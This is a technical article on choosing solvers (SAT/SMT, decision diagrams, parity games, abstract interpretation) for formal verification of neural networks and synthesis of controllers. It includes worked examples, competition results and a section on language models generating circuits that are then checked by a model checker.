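# Choosing solver technologies for scalable formal guarantees on AI behavior

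## What a solver is asked to prove about an AI system

A formal guarantee about an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Ordinary testing cannot supply this proof, because a neural network that handles a million inputs without a failure may still fail on the next one. The international standard on formal methods for neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023) likewise states that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

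The program that finds or checks such a proof is called a solver. Chip designers and software engineers relied on solvers long before anyone applied one to a neural network, and much of the technology carries over. Since 2020, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared the tools that researchers build for networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on thirteen of them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

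### The parts of a guarantee

Before a solver can start, someone has to fix the system, the set of inputs and the property. The system means one particular object, which for a neural network is usually a file of weights. Change the weights and the proof lapses. The set of inputs might be every image close to a given photograph, or every combination of speed and distance that an aircraft could meet. For a controller that runs indefinitely, a description of the environment takes its place: which events can happen, and in what order. The property is a precise statement of what the system must do across that whole set. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form for a network f:

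for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

P picks out the inputs that matter, and Q describes the acceptable outputs. The solver searches for a counterexample, an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. If it returns "sat" (satisfiable), a counterexample exists and the solver normally supplies it. "Sat" therefore means the property is false, although the label sounds like success. If the solver returns "unsat", no counterexample exists and the property is proved. It may also return "unknown", which means it stopped or ran out of time before determining whether a counterexample exists.

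A solver is sound if it never reports "verified" when the property is false, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys only sound methods, but many of them are incomplete because they use approximations to run faster. Such a solver might compute a region that contains every output the network can produce, along with some other points. If the whole region is acceptable, the property holds. If part of it is not, the unacceptable points may be ones the network never produces. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) calls such an apparent violation a false alarm. A sound but incomplete solver has to return "unknown" when it cannot rule out a false alarm.

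The 2026 competition had an entry of this kind, SuperSimple, and one that errs in the opposite direction, SobolBox. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal tool that first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property by approximation, and reports "unknown" if both fail. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs by sampling. The estimated range can be too small, so its author describes its "unsat" answers as high-confidence but unsound. These answers may be useful evidence, but they are not guarantees in the sense used here.

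All of this is verification, which checks a system that already exists. Synthesis starts from a property and a description of the environment, and either constructs a controller that satisfies the property or shows that none exists. For example, a controller that shares one printer between two offices must never grant both offices access at once, and must eventually grant every request. A controller that alternates between the offices meets both requirements. If it must also grant each request the instant it arrives, no controller can work, because both offices may ask at the same time. A synthesis tool can prove this before anyone writes the code. *SemML 2.0* (2026) presents a tool for synthesising controllers from rules about behaviour over time.

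### What a ReLU network computes

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a feed-forward network as a sequence of layers, each with a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function. A layer takes a vector x, computes A·x + b, and applies the activation function to the result. Its output is the next layer's input, and nothing flows backwards. In a ReLU network the activation function is the rectified linear unit, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. (Some layers, most often the last, skip this step.)

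The weighted sums are linear, and computers handle linear constraints well even when there are a great many of them. The ReLU is where the trouble starts. To express y = ReLU(z) in logic, Bollig needs an "or":

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

Fixing the case for every ReLU makes the network a single linear function, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs, tiny by current standards, allows up to about 10⁹⁰. Many combinations never arise. If a ReLU's input stays positive over the whole input set, for example, the solver needs to consider only one of its cases. Unstable neurons, whose input can be positive or negative within the input set, take the most work to analyze and make the problem computationally hard in the worst case.

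A network small enough to solve by hand shows the pattern. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and it computes

z1 = x1 + x2,  z2 = x1 − x2,  y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2).

The property is that y is at most 2.5. Both z1 and z2 range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable and there are four cases.

| z1 | z2 | y equals | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 |
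| positive | zero or negative | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| zero or negative | positive | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, and the network reaches it whenever x1 = 1, whatever x2 is. The property holds with 0.5 to spare, so an approximate method proves it if and only if it overestimates the maximum by 0.5 or less. Each method described below is applied to this same network.

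### Writing the property down

Researchers most often ask for local robustness, which requires that a classifier's answer not change within a small distance of a given input. Let x₀ be an image, c the class that the network assigns to it, and ε the allowed distance. The formula is:

for every x: if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then f(x)_c > f(x)_j for every other class j.

One of the competition's benchmarks uses small colour images with 3,072 pixel values and sets ε to 1/255, a single step of brightness. Each value can go down one step, stay the same or go up one step. Even this small range allows roughly 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images around one photograph, too many to test individually.

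The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of one image, which is narrower than the word "robust" suggests. It also doesn't establish that c is the right answer, so a network can be robust around a picture of a dog that it classifies as a cat. The underlying problem, according to Bollig, is that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would have little need for the network.

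When a network has a narrow job, engineers can write if-then rules about that job. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five inputs (distances, angles and speeds), scores five possible advisories, and chooses the one with the lowest score. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one of the benchmark's rules, Property 3: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The solver is given the "if" part as an interval for each of the five inputs, and the "then" part as a requirement that at least one other advisory score lower than "clear of conflict".

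The solver must be given the negation of the property. A violation of Property 3 is an input in those intervals for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four, so all four inequalities must hold together. Robustness is violated if even one rival class scores at least as high as c, so its inequalities are joined with "or". The user has to write the negation by hand, and a mistake can make the solver search for the wrong thing. For the two-input network above, if the user wrote "y is at most 2.5" instead of "y is greater than 2.5", the solver would answer "sat" and return a harmless input, such as x1 = x2 = 0, as though it were a violation.

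A controller also needs rules about time. "Every request is eventually granted" becomes, in linear temporal logic,

G (request → F grant),

where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". No finite record of behaviour can refute this rule, because the grant might always come next. A violation is an endless run in which some request waits forever. In a system with finitely many states, such a run must sooner or later return to a state it has already visited, so a solver can look for the loop.

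Rules about time can also apply to neural networks. In Bollig's example, a controller must bring a variable back below a critical threshold soon after the variable reaches it. Checking this differs from checking a network on its own because, in a feedback loop, each output changes the world and therefore the next input. A braking network might satisfy "brake whenever the gap is under 20 metres" on every input and still let a fast car crash, because braking at 20 metres is too late. A guarantee about the loop therefore needs a model of the car as well as the network, and it can be no more reliable than the model of the car.

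### VNN-LIB, the common format

Most network verifiers read the property from a file in a language called VNN-LIB, and the network from a separate file in a format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the running example comes to five lines:

```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= X1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X1 1.0))
(assert (> Y0 2.5))
```

X stands for inputs and Y for outputs. The last line states the violation. Specifications of larger properties quickly get long. Cordeiro and colleagues count a couple of thousand lines for the robustness of one image classifier around one image.

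Version 1.0 had worse faults than length. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four: it had no formal syntax, so solvers accepted incompatible variants; it couldn't specify what kind of numbers the solver should reason about; it didn't define what a query means; and it allowed only one network, with one input and one output. Benchmark designers worked around the limits by altering the network. For example, one property compared a network's output with a linear function of its input, so its proposers had to add a connection that carried the inputs through to the output. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the replacement in December 2025.

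A version 2.0 file begins by declaring each network, with a numeric type and a shape for every input and output. The type matters because deployed networks compute with finite-precision numbers, while many solvers reason about exact real numbers. A user who writes the type "real" allows the solver to use exact real numbers and accepts that the verdict may not hold for the deployed network.

Ladner and colleagues also count nonlinear operations among the gains. Part of this gain is clarity, because version 1.0 had no formal grammar defining which expressions were legal. Roy and colleagues say the arithmetic operators are the same as in version 1.0, but the new grammar clearly lets a property multiply two variables. The grammar still has no sines or cosines, so a benchmark about power grids has to compute them inside the network file.

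Support for several networks in one property is probably the change with the widest consequences. Some properties compare two runs of the same network, such as fairness, which in Bollig's formulation requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision. Others compare two networks, such as a model before and after retraining. Previously users merged the copies into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. Now a declaration can mark a second network as "equal-to" the first, or as "isomorphic-to" it, meaning that it has the same structure but different weights. A solver can then reuse what it has deduced about one network when it analyses the other. Properties can also refer to values at a network's hidden layers.

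Version 2.0 caught on quickly. At the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the main track included a version 2.0 file, and four in the second track came only in version 2.0. Tools handled most of the new files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file used a construct they did not support. The format still cannot express temporal rules because it describes a fixed set of inputs and outputs.

### Four solver technologies

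A SAT solver decides whether a formula over true/false variables can be made true. An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with a procedure for another theory, such as linear arithmetic over real numbers. Engineers use these solvers to synthesise finite controllers and to verify neural networks case by case.

A binary decision diagram is a compressed graph that represents every input for which a true/false function is true. It suits systems with finitely many states, especially in synthesis.

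Mixed-integer linear programming optimises a linear function under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. It can compute a ReLU network's largest output directly, using a zero-or-one variable for each unstable neuron to encode whether the neuron is active or inactive.

Abstract interpretation runs a network on simple sets, such as intervals, that contain all its possible values, instead of on single values. It is fast but approximate, so the leading network verifiers combine it with branch and bound, which splits an unsettled problem into smaller cases and tries each one.

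### What a chooser has to settle first

The kind of state a system has is the first thing to consider when choosing a solver, because it rules out the most options. A controller that reads switches and sends grants has finitely many states, so temporal rules suit it. A network that reads speeds or pixels has continuous inputs, so it needs a solver that can reason about real numbers or sets of them.

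The size of the network and the size of the input set both matter. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest image classifier in the 2026 competition has 138 million, but some of the properties to be proved about it let only a single pixel change.

Someone must also decide whether "unknown" is an acceptable answer. In the competition's main track, SuperSimple reached a verdict on 1,551 of the 3,373 instances, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on 3,164. If a user can discard an unverified network and train another, SuperSimple may be enough. A regulator who needs an answer about one particular network does not have that option. The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong verdict.

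The choice of solver depends partly on how often the model changes. A team that verifies a controller once, before it goes into an aircraft, can let the solver run for days, but a team that retrains every week needs a solver that can reuse some of the previous week's work.

The last question is how much assurance the user needs in the solver's verdict. A "sat" answer is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on the counterexample and look at the output. An "unsat" answer comes with no counterexample to run, so the user must either trust the solver's code and arithmetic or ask for a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, though its organisers name them as a long-term goal.

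## Building a finite-state controller: decision diagrams, SAT and parity games

Synthesis is harder than verification because it must produce a controller that responds correctly to everything the environment might do, for as long as the controller runs. Computer scientists treat this as a game between the controller and its environment. In each round the environment chooses the inputs (a request arrives, a sensor changes) and the controller chooses the outputs. The controller wins if the resulting run satisfies the property. A strategy that wins against every possible environment is the finished controller. If there is no such strategy, the specification is unrealisable, and the environment has a strategy that defeats every controller. Some tools return that strategy so the engineer can see what went wrong.

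### The safety game

The simplest properties require that something bad never happens. Suppose a buffer can hold three items. In each round, up to two items arrive, the controller may then remove one, and the property is that at most three remain. A solver starts with the levels that satisfy the property, 0 to 3. It removes every level from which the environment can force the buffer out of the set, then repeats this with the smaller set.

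| Pass | Levels in the set | Level removed | Why: two arrivals and one removal leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4, which breaks the property |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 3, which has already gone |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2, which has already gone |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1, which has already gone |

Nothing is left, so no controller can work. Even an empty buffer overflows after four rounds of two arrivals.

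If at most one item can arrive per round, the controller removes it. The first pass then eliminates no levels, so every level is winning. When a pass leaves the set unchanged, the set is a fixpoint. This fixpoint is the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can stay safe forever. The procedure always stops because a finite set cannot keep shrinking.

The yearly reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, began in 2014 with problems of exactly this kind. Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, in *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)*, describe the same computation from the environment's side. If S is a set of states from which the environment already wins, the solver adds to it

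UPRE(S) = the states s for which some input u exists such that, for every output c, the next state lies in S,

and goes on until S stops growing. The states outside S are the winning region. The cost of synthesis comes from the "some … for every" in this formula. Checking a finished controller needs only the "some", because the controller has already fixed its outputs.

To turn the winning region into a controller, the solver lists, for each state and input, every output that keeps the game inside the region. Often there are several, and any of them is correct, so tools choose the ones that give a small circuit.

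### Binary decision diagrams

A circuit with 100 one-bit memories has about 10³⁰ states, too many for a program to list as it could list four buffer levels. Most of the tools in the first competition therefore stored a set of states as a true/false function of the bits, represented as a binary decision diagram (BDD).

A BDD can be pictured as a decision tree that tests the bits one at a time, always in the same order, with identical subtrees merged and any test removed if its two branches lead to the same place. A high bit and a low bit can encode the buffer level. The set {0, 1} contains exactly the levels whose high bit is 0, so its diagram has a single test. The set of all 100-bit states whose first bit is 0 also takes a single test, although it has more than 10²⁹ members.

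Randal Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, proved that once the order of the tests is fixed, each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. So to tell whether the last pass of a fixpoint computation changed the set, the solver only has to check whether two diagrams are the same. Union, intersection and the "some" and "every" of UPRE also work directly on diagrams, and the computation each operation needs depends on the number of nodes, not the number of states.

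The weakness is the order. Bryant's example is the function

(a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or … or (aₙ and bₙ).

If the diagram tests each a next to its own b, it needs 2n tests. If it tests all the a's before any of the b's, it needs a separate path for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of a values, which brings the total to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 tests. For n = 20, the first order needs 40 tests and the second about two million. For some functions, no order helps. Bryant showed that integer multiplication is one of them, so BDDs are a poor fit for systems that multiply variables.

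Tools handle this by changing the order while they run. Jacobs and colleagues reported in 2014 that algorithms without reordering are usually not competitive. They also described ways to keep the diagrams small. The solver can keep one function per memory bit and substitute it where needed, instead of building one big diagram of all the system's moves. It can delete diagrams as soon as it has finished with them, because leftovers take up memory and slow down reordering. For very large systems, it can track only some of the bits, compute an upper and a lower estimate of UPRE, and add detail only if the two estimates give different winners.

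### Promises about the future: GR(1)

A safety game cannot express "every request is eventually granted", since no single moment breaks that rule. Full linear temporal logic (LTL) can, but in the worst case the time for synthesis is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. One response is to allow only formulas of a convenient shape. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, use a fragment called GR(1), whose central part is

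(GF a₁ and … and GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ and … and GF gₙ).

GF means "again and again, forever". If the environment keeps making each a come true, the controller must keep making each g come true. Safety rules also limit the moves each side may make. The request rule fits this form once the engineer adds a bit that records whether a request is waiting. The guarantee is then that, again and again, no request is waiting.

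The solver handles this with three nested fixpoints. The number of operations on whole sets grows at most in proportion to m·n·N², where N is the number of states. The fragment avoids the doubly exponential blow-up in the formula, but size remains a problem because N still doubles with every added bit. Bloem and colleagues used the method to synthesise an arbiter for a real hardware bus, ARM's AMBA. For a controller whose requirements have the form "if the environment behaves, keep doing these things", GR(1) with BDDs is still the natural first choice.

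### Searching for a small controller with SAT

A SAT solver finds one controller instead of computing the set of all winning states, and it can look for a small controller first. *Bounded Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2013) fixes the number of controller states, encodes "some controller of this size satisfies the property" as a formula, and raises the number if the solver returns "unsat".

For example, a one-state controller for a printer shared by two offices has no memory, so its output depends only on the current requests. If both offices ask at every moment, it gives the same output every time and at least one office waits forever, so the solver reports "unsat". With two states, the solver can find a controller that alternates between the offices.

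The formula must rule out endless waiting, but it can describe only finitely many things. Finkbeiner and Schewe first translate the property into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a run and has some states marked as rejecting. The run satisfies the property if it visits rejecting states only finitely often. The encoding then assigns a number to every reachable pair of controller state and automaton state. This number may never fall along a run and must rise at each rejecting state. A loop through a rejecting state would need a number larger than itself, so the solver cannot produce a controller that contains such a loop.

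An "unsat" result for one controller size does not rule out a larger controller. Tools therefore also search in parallel for an environment strategy that would prove the specification unrealisable.

A variant of the method leaves the controller's size open and limits the number of visits to rejecting states, which turns the problem back into a safety game. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez et al., 2024) cites figures from the developers of the tool Acacia bonsai that suggest small limits usually suffice. Of 667 benchmarks that the tool solved, 546 needed a limit of 2 and none needed more than 8. The sample is slightly biased in the method's favor because it contains only problems that the tool solved in about a minute.

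Some tools use quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) instead of plain SAT. A QBF can express "for every input" directly, while a SAT formula may have to list each combination of inputs. However, QBF is harder to solve than SAT.

SAT solvers can also compute winning regions. In *SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs*, Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl (2014) start with all safe states and use the solver to find one from which the environment can force the system out of the set. They then add a clause that excludes this state and as many similar ones as they can justify. In the buffer with two arrivals, the solver might first find level 3 and then level 2, which the single clause "the high bit is 0" excludes together. This method avoids the memory blow-up of BDDs, but the solver may have to find many bad states one after another.

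### Automata and parity games

The current leading tools for full temporal logic translate the formula into a deterministic automaton, in which each state and input lead to exactly one next state. The automaton defines a parity game, in which each automaton state has a number and the controller wins a run if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

The requirement "every request is eventually granted" needs only two states, "nothing waiting", numbered 0, and "request waiting", numbered 1. If the controller eventually grants every request, the run keeps returning to 0, so the smallest recurring number is 0 and the controller wins. If a request waits forever, only 1 recurs and the controller loses. More complicated formulas need more numbers, but the smallest recurring number still determines the winner.

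Solving the game is usually easier than building the automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Strix, a tool from 2018, does both at the same time. It prioritizes relevant states and stops as soon as the part of the automaton it has built is enough to determine the winner.

SemML adds machine learning to this idea. Each state of its automaton is labelled with formulas that describe what the run must still satisfy. A trained model uses features of the label to predict which moves will win, and the tool explores those first. Another model, new in *SemML 2.0*, predicts which player's side to explore first. A bad prediction only slows the search, because the game solver must still establish the win. The developers trained the models on synthetic formulas, not competition problems, so the models cannot have memorised the benchmarks.

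Once the tool has a strategy, it must turn it into a controller. SemML 2.0 expresses the strategy as a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its state and the current input. It then uses a SAT solver to shrink the machine and BDDs to convert it into a circuit. A "fast mode" that skips the SAT step solves slightly more problems but produces larger circuits, by a factor of roughly 1.7 on the competition's quality scale.

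### What the competitions have found

The first SYNTCOMP had 569 safety problems and five tools from five research groups. BDD-based tools dominated, though one entrant, Demiurge, used SAT and QBF. Interest later moved to temporal logic. In 2018, Simple BDD Solver was the only updated tool in the safety track, and the rankings did not change from 2017. No group has submitted a new safety tool since then, at least up to 2021.

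The temporal-logic track compares more methods. The table gives the problems solved, from the 2018–2021 report by Jacobs and colleagues.

| Tool | Method | 2018 (of 286) | 2019 (of 434) | 2020 (of 434) | 2021 (of 924) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strix | parity game | 267 | 418 | 424 | 827 |
| ltlsynt | parity game | 239 | 361 | 398 | 745 |
| BoSy | bounded synthesis; BDDs, SAT and QBF | 244 | – | – | – |
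| Party/Kid, later sdf | bounded synthesis; BDDs | 242 | – | – | 730 |
| BoWSer | bounded synthesis; SAT | 212 | – | – | – |
| Otus | parity game; BDDs | – | – | – | 542 |

(The same report elsewhere gives 346 problems for 2019 and 2020 and 942 for 2021, so the counts are better for comparing tools than for comparing years.)

Strix won every year, but the gap between parity games and bounded synthesis is narrower than the ranking suggests. Of the 942 problems counted for 2021, the parity-game tools together solved 842 and the bounded-synthesis tools 761, including 27 that no parity-game tool solved. The problems that the parity-game tools failed to solve had long formulas and many inputs, with a median of 10 inputs against 4 overall. Long formulas can produce enormous automata, which bounded synthesis avoids building. Bounded synthesis has trouble when the smallest controller is large or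 when a promise takes a long time to fulfil. Someone with a hard specification would do well to run one tool of each kind.

BDDs did best when the automaton was supplied. In a track that provided parity games directly, Knor took 12.71 seconds in 2020 to solve 122 games one state at a time, and 1.57 seconds when it stored them as BDDs. A year later, the BDD version solved 216 of 217 deliberately hard games, while Strix solved 150. Decision diagrams are also doing well on a related problem, where the controller has to finish a task in finite time. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and Piterman, 2026) presents a tool that translates such a specification directly into an array of BDDs and solves the game while building it. The tool outperforms existing ones on the paper's own benchmarks.

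Strix stopped competing in 2023. SemML won the 2024 track for deciding whether a controller exists, according to Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues in *SemML* (2025). In 2025, ltlsynt beat SemML by 1,297 to 1,295 on the synthesis track's 1,586 problems. The developers of SemML 2.0 say that new benchmarks triggered a trivial bug in their tool, and that ltlsynt had not changed since 2024. They then ran all the tools on 1,585 of the problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each.

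| Tool | Decides whether a controller exists | Produces a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | 1,273 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,213 |

The developers ran this comparison themselves, but in it the 2025 winner comes last and a tool that no longer competes comes second. The differences are also bigger than they look, because all the tools solved 924 of the problems within ten seconds and none could solve 128, leaving only 533 to separate them. It is less clear how much of SemML's progress is due to machine learning. Version 2.0 decides 51 more problems than version 1.0, which its developers attribute to both better guidance and better engineering. The larger gain, 102 more circuits, came with the new methods for writing the controller down.

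SYNT 2026, the workshop that hosts the competition, scheduled the 2026 results for 25 July. They may have changed this order.

### Language models as synthesisers

A general-purpose language model has solved the most 2025 problems. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues gave each specification to a reasoning model and asked for a circuit in the hardware language Verilog. If the model classified the specification as unrealisable, it had to write the environment's winning strategy instead. A model checker, which checks every possible run of a finite-state system, then either proved the circuit correct or returned a run that broke the specification. The model used that run to repair its design.

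GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of repair. With reasoning switched off, it solved only 123. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 1,193 at the first attempt and 1,355 after repair. Schmitt and colleagues compare these figures with ltlsynt and SemML 1.0 but not with SemML 2.0, whose fast mode produces 1,392 circuits under a shorter time limit. GPT-5.5 is probably still ahead, but by less than the published margin.

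The guarantee is as good as that of any other tool, because it comes from the model checker and not from the language model. However, the method is incomplete. A dedicated solver with enough time and memory will eventually find a controller or prove that none exists, but five failed attempts by a language model don't prove that there is none. When the researchers asked for one design that works for any number of clients, no model checker could decide the general case, so they checked particular numbers of clients and could not guarantee that the design works for others.

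One version of the experiment started from specifications in plain English. The language model translated each of 57 descriptions into temporal logic and then designed a circuit. On average, about 34 circuits passed the check against the model's own translation, but only about 26 of those also passed against the specification that people had written. The other eight or so were proved to meet a specification that didn't match what the designers wanted. A person should therefore read any specification that a model writes.

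### Controllers with unbounded numbers

All these tools need finitely many states, but a position or bank balance that a controller tracks may have no natural limit. Synthesis over unlimited integers is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. *sweap* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman, 2026) still solves surprisingly many cases by using a finite-state tool as a component.

The tool sweap replaces each number with the interval it lies in. If the specification compares x with 0, 4 and 10, there are four intervals, and two bits can record which one x is in. Sweap passes this simplified game to Strix or SemML. A controller that wins the simplified game also wins the original. If the environment wins, its strategy may rely on a move that the actual values do not allow, in which case sweap adds the missing facts and tries again. From the start, sweap also includes the fact that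 a number that keeps going up and never comes down eventually passes any limit. Earlier tools of this design could keep adding details forever without establishing this.

With ten minutes per problem, sweap produced controllers for 165 of 200 solvable problems, and its main rival, Issy, for 126. Better finite-state solvers help sweap directly. On another set of 95 problems, replacing Strix with SemML let it solve seven more. But SemML raises sweap's memory needs to at least 40 GiB, while earlier comparisons ran Issy in 4 to 6 GiB. In each round, sweap also restarts the finite-state solver from scratch, although successive games differ only slightly. SemML's developers list an incremental version as future work.

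### Shields for learned policies

Synthesis can also protect systems that cannot themselves be synthesised. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, may be a neural network far too large for a solver. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) leave the policy unchanged and place a small synthesised controller, called a shield, between it and its environment.

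The shield is the winning region of a safety game, together with the list of outputs that keep the system inside it. The shield can check each action the policy proposes and replace any that is not on the list with a safe one, or it can give the policy the list beforehand to choose from. For example, a learned policy might decide when to remove an item from the buffer with at most one arrival per round. The shield overrides the policy only when the buffer is full, an item arrives and the policy proposes not to remove one. Because the proof does not depend on the policy, the guarantee holds even during training, when the policy is at its worst, and after any change to the network.

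The proof does rely on strong assumptions about the environment. The model can leave out probabilities and rewards, but it must allow everything that can really happen. If two items arrive when the buffer is full, four remain whatever the shield does. The shield must also receive the true state. If a sensor reports two items when there are three, the guarantee fails. A more cautious model may leave no shield to build. One that allows two arrivals is more likely to cover what really happens, but its winning region is empty. The engineer therefore has to find the most permissive environment model for which a shield still exists, then argue from evidence outside the solver that the real environment stays within it.

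The computation needed to build a shield grows with the size of the environment model, not the policy. For continuous quantities such as speed and distance, the standard method divides the space into a grid. With 100 intervals per variable, four variables give 10⁸ cells and six give 10¹². *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) changes the coordinates so that a coarse grid fits the problem. For example, a ring-shaped safe zone needs many small squares in ordinary coordinates but only a few cells in polar coordinates. In three case studies this beat the standard method by several orders of magnitude, though in two of them the researchers chose the coordinates using their knowledge of the system.

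The grid grows even faster when several agents share the same space, because a single shield must track them all. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent its own shield, which may rely on what the other shields guarantee. In their two case studies, this cut the computation from hours to seconds. The method works only if the group's safety rule follows from rules that each agent can keep separately.

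## Verifying a network case by case: SAT and SMT solvers

A solver can in principle verify a ReLU network by checking every on/off combination of its neurons, but there are usually far too many. SAT solvers have the same problem with true/false variables. They deal with it mainly through conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which records the cause of each dead end so that the search never runs into it again. Researchers have spent about a decade trying to get the same benefit for neural networks.

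### Clause learning

A SAT solver receives its problem as a list of clauses, each a set of conditions joined by "or". Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with an example that has five variables. With the variables renamed, its clauses are:

- not a, or b
- not b, or c
- not a, or d, or e
- not c, or not d

The solver first decides, meaning it picks a variable and guesses its value. Suppose its third guess made e false, its fourth and fifth concerned other variables, and its sixth makes a true. It then propagates, filling in every value that the clauses now force. Since a is true, b must be true, and therefore c. Since a is true and e is false, d must also be true. But the last clause forbids c and d from both being true, so the solver has reached a contradiction.

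It traces the contradiction back to two guesses, "a is true" and "e is false", and adds the clause "not a, or e" to the list. Then it jumps back to the third guess, undoing "a is true" along with the fourth and fifth guesses, which had nothing to do with the contradiction. Since e is still false, the new clause immediately makes a false.

The new clause follows from the old ones, so adding it can't change the answer, but it can keep the solver from reaching the same contradiction again under many different combinations of the other variables. If the solver gives every variable a value without a contradiction, the answer is "sat". If it reaches a contradiction that depends on no guess, the answer is "unsat". Solvers also restart from time to time, dropping all their guesses but keeping the learned clauses, in case an early guess was bad.

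### Adding arithmetic: DPLL(T)

True/false variables can record which ReLUs are on, but they can't express arithmetic constraints such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0. An SMT solver therefore combines a SAT solver with a theory solver, which handles these constraints. In the standard design, DPLL(T), the SAT solver sets some of the ReLUs to on or off, and the theory solver checks whether any input fits those settings and violates the property. If none does, the SAT solver adds a clause that rules out that combination of settings.

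On the two-input network from the first section, the solver looks for an input that makes y greater than 2.5.

1. It guesses that the first ReLU is off. Then y = ReLU(x1 − x2), which is at most 2. This contradicts y > 2.5, so the solver learns "the first ReLU is on".
2. It guesses that the second ReLU is off. By symmetry, y is again at most 2, and the solver learns "the second ReLU is on".
3. The two clauses now force both ReLUs on, so y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. No guess remains to undo, and the answer is "unsat".

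That makes three conflicts. Plain case-splitting would also need three (first neuron off; first on and second off; both on), so clause learning saves nothing on a network this small. It helps when a contradiction depends on only a few of the current guesses. In a network with 300 unstable neurons, a clause about two of them rules out a quarter of all combinations, while a clause about 40 rules out roughly one in a trillion, which may be little more than the case the solver has just finished.

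### Reluplex: repair first, split later

General-purpose SMT solvers can take a ReLU network encoded as a formula, but they handle such formulas poorly. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave four of these solvers eight simple, satisfiable queries, with a limit of four hours each. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. The researchers attribute these results to the solvers' exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs. Their own tool, Reluplex, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

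Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their allowed ranges. Simplex brings these back into range one at a time, adjusting others to keep the equations true. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables. It temporarily allows the output value to differ from the ReLU of the input value, and repairs these mismatches as well as the out-of-range values.

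To see this on the two-input network, suppose someone asks for an input that makes y at least 1.5. Call the outputs of the two ReLUs r1 and r2, and start with every variable at 0. A run could go like this:

- y is too small, so raise it to 1.5. Since y = r1 + r2, r1 also rises to 1.5.
- The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 1.5. Raise its input, z1, to 1.5.
- Since z1 = x1 + x2 and neither may exceed 1, set x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5.
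- That makes z2 = 0.5 while r2 is still 0. Raise r2 to 0.5, which takes y to 2.

The values now satisfy every constraint, so the solver returns "sat" without having to split any ReLU into its on and off cases. When the query is y > 2.5, no values satisfy the constraints, and repairs alone can't prove this. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times.

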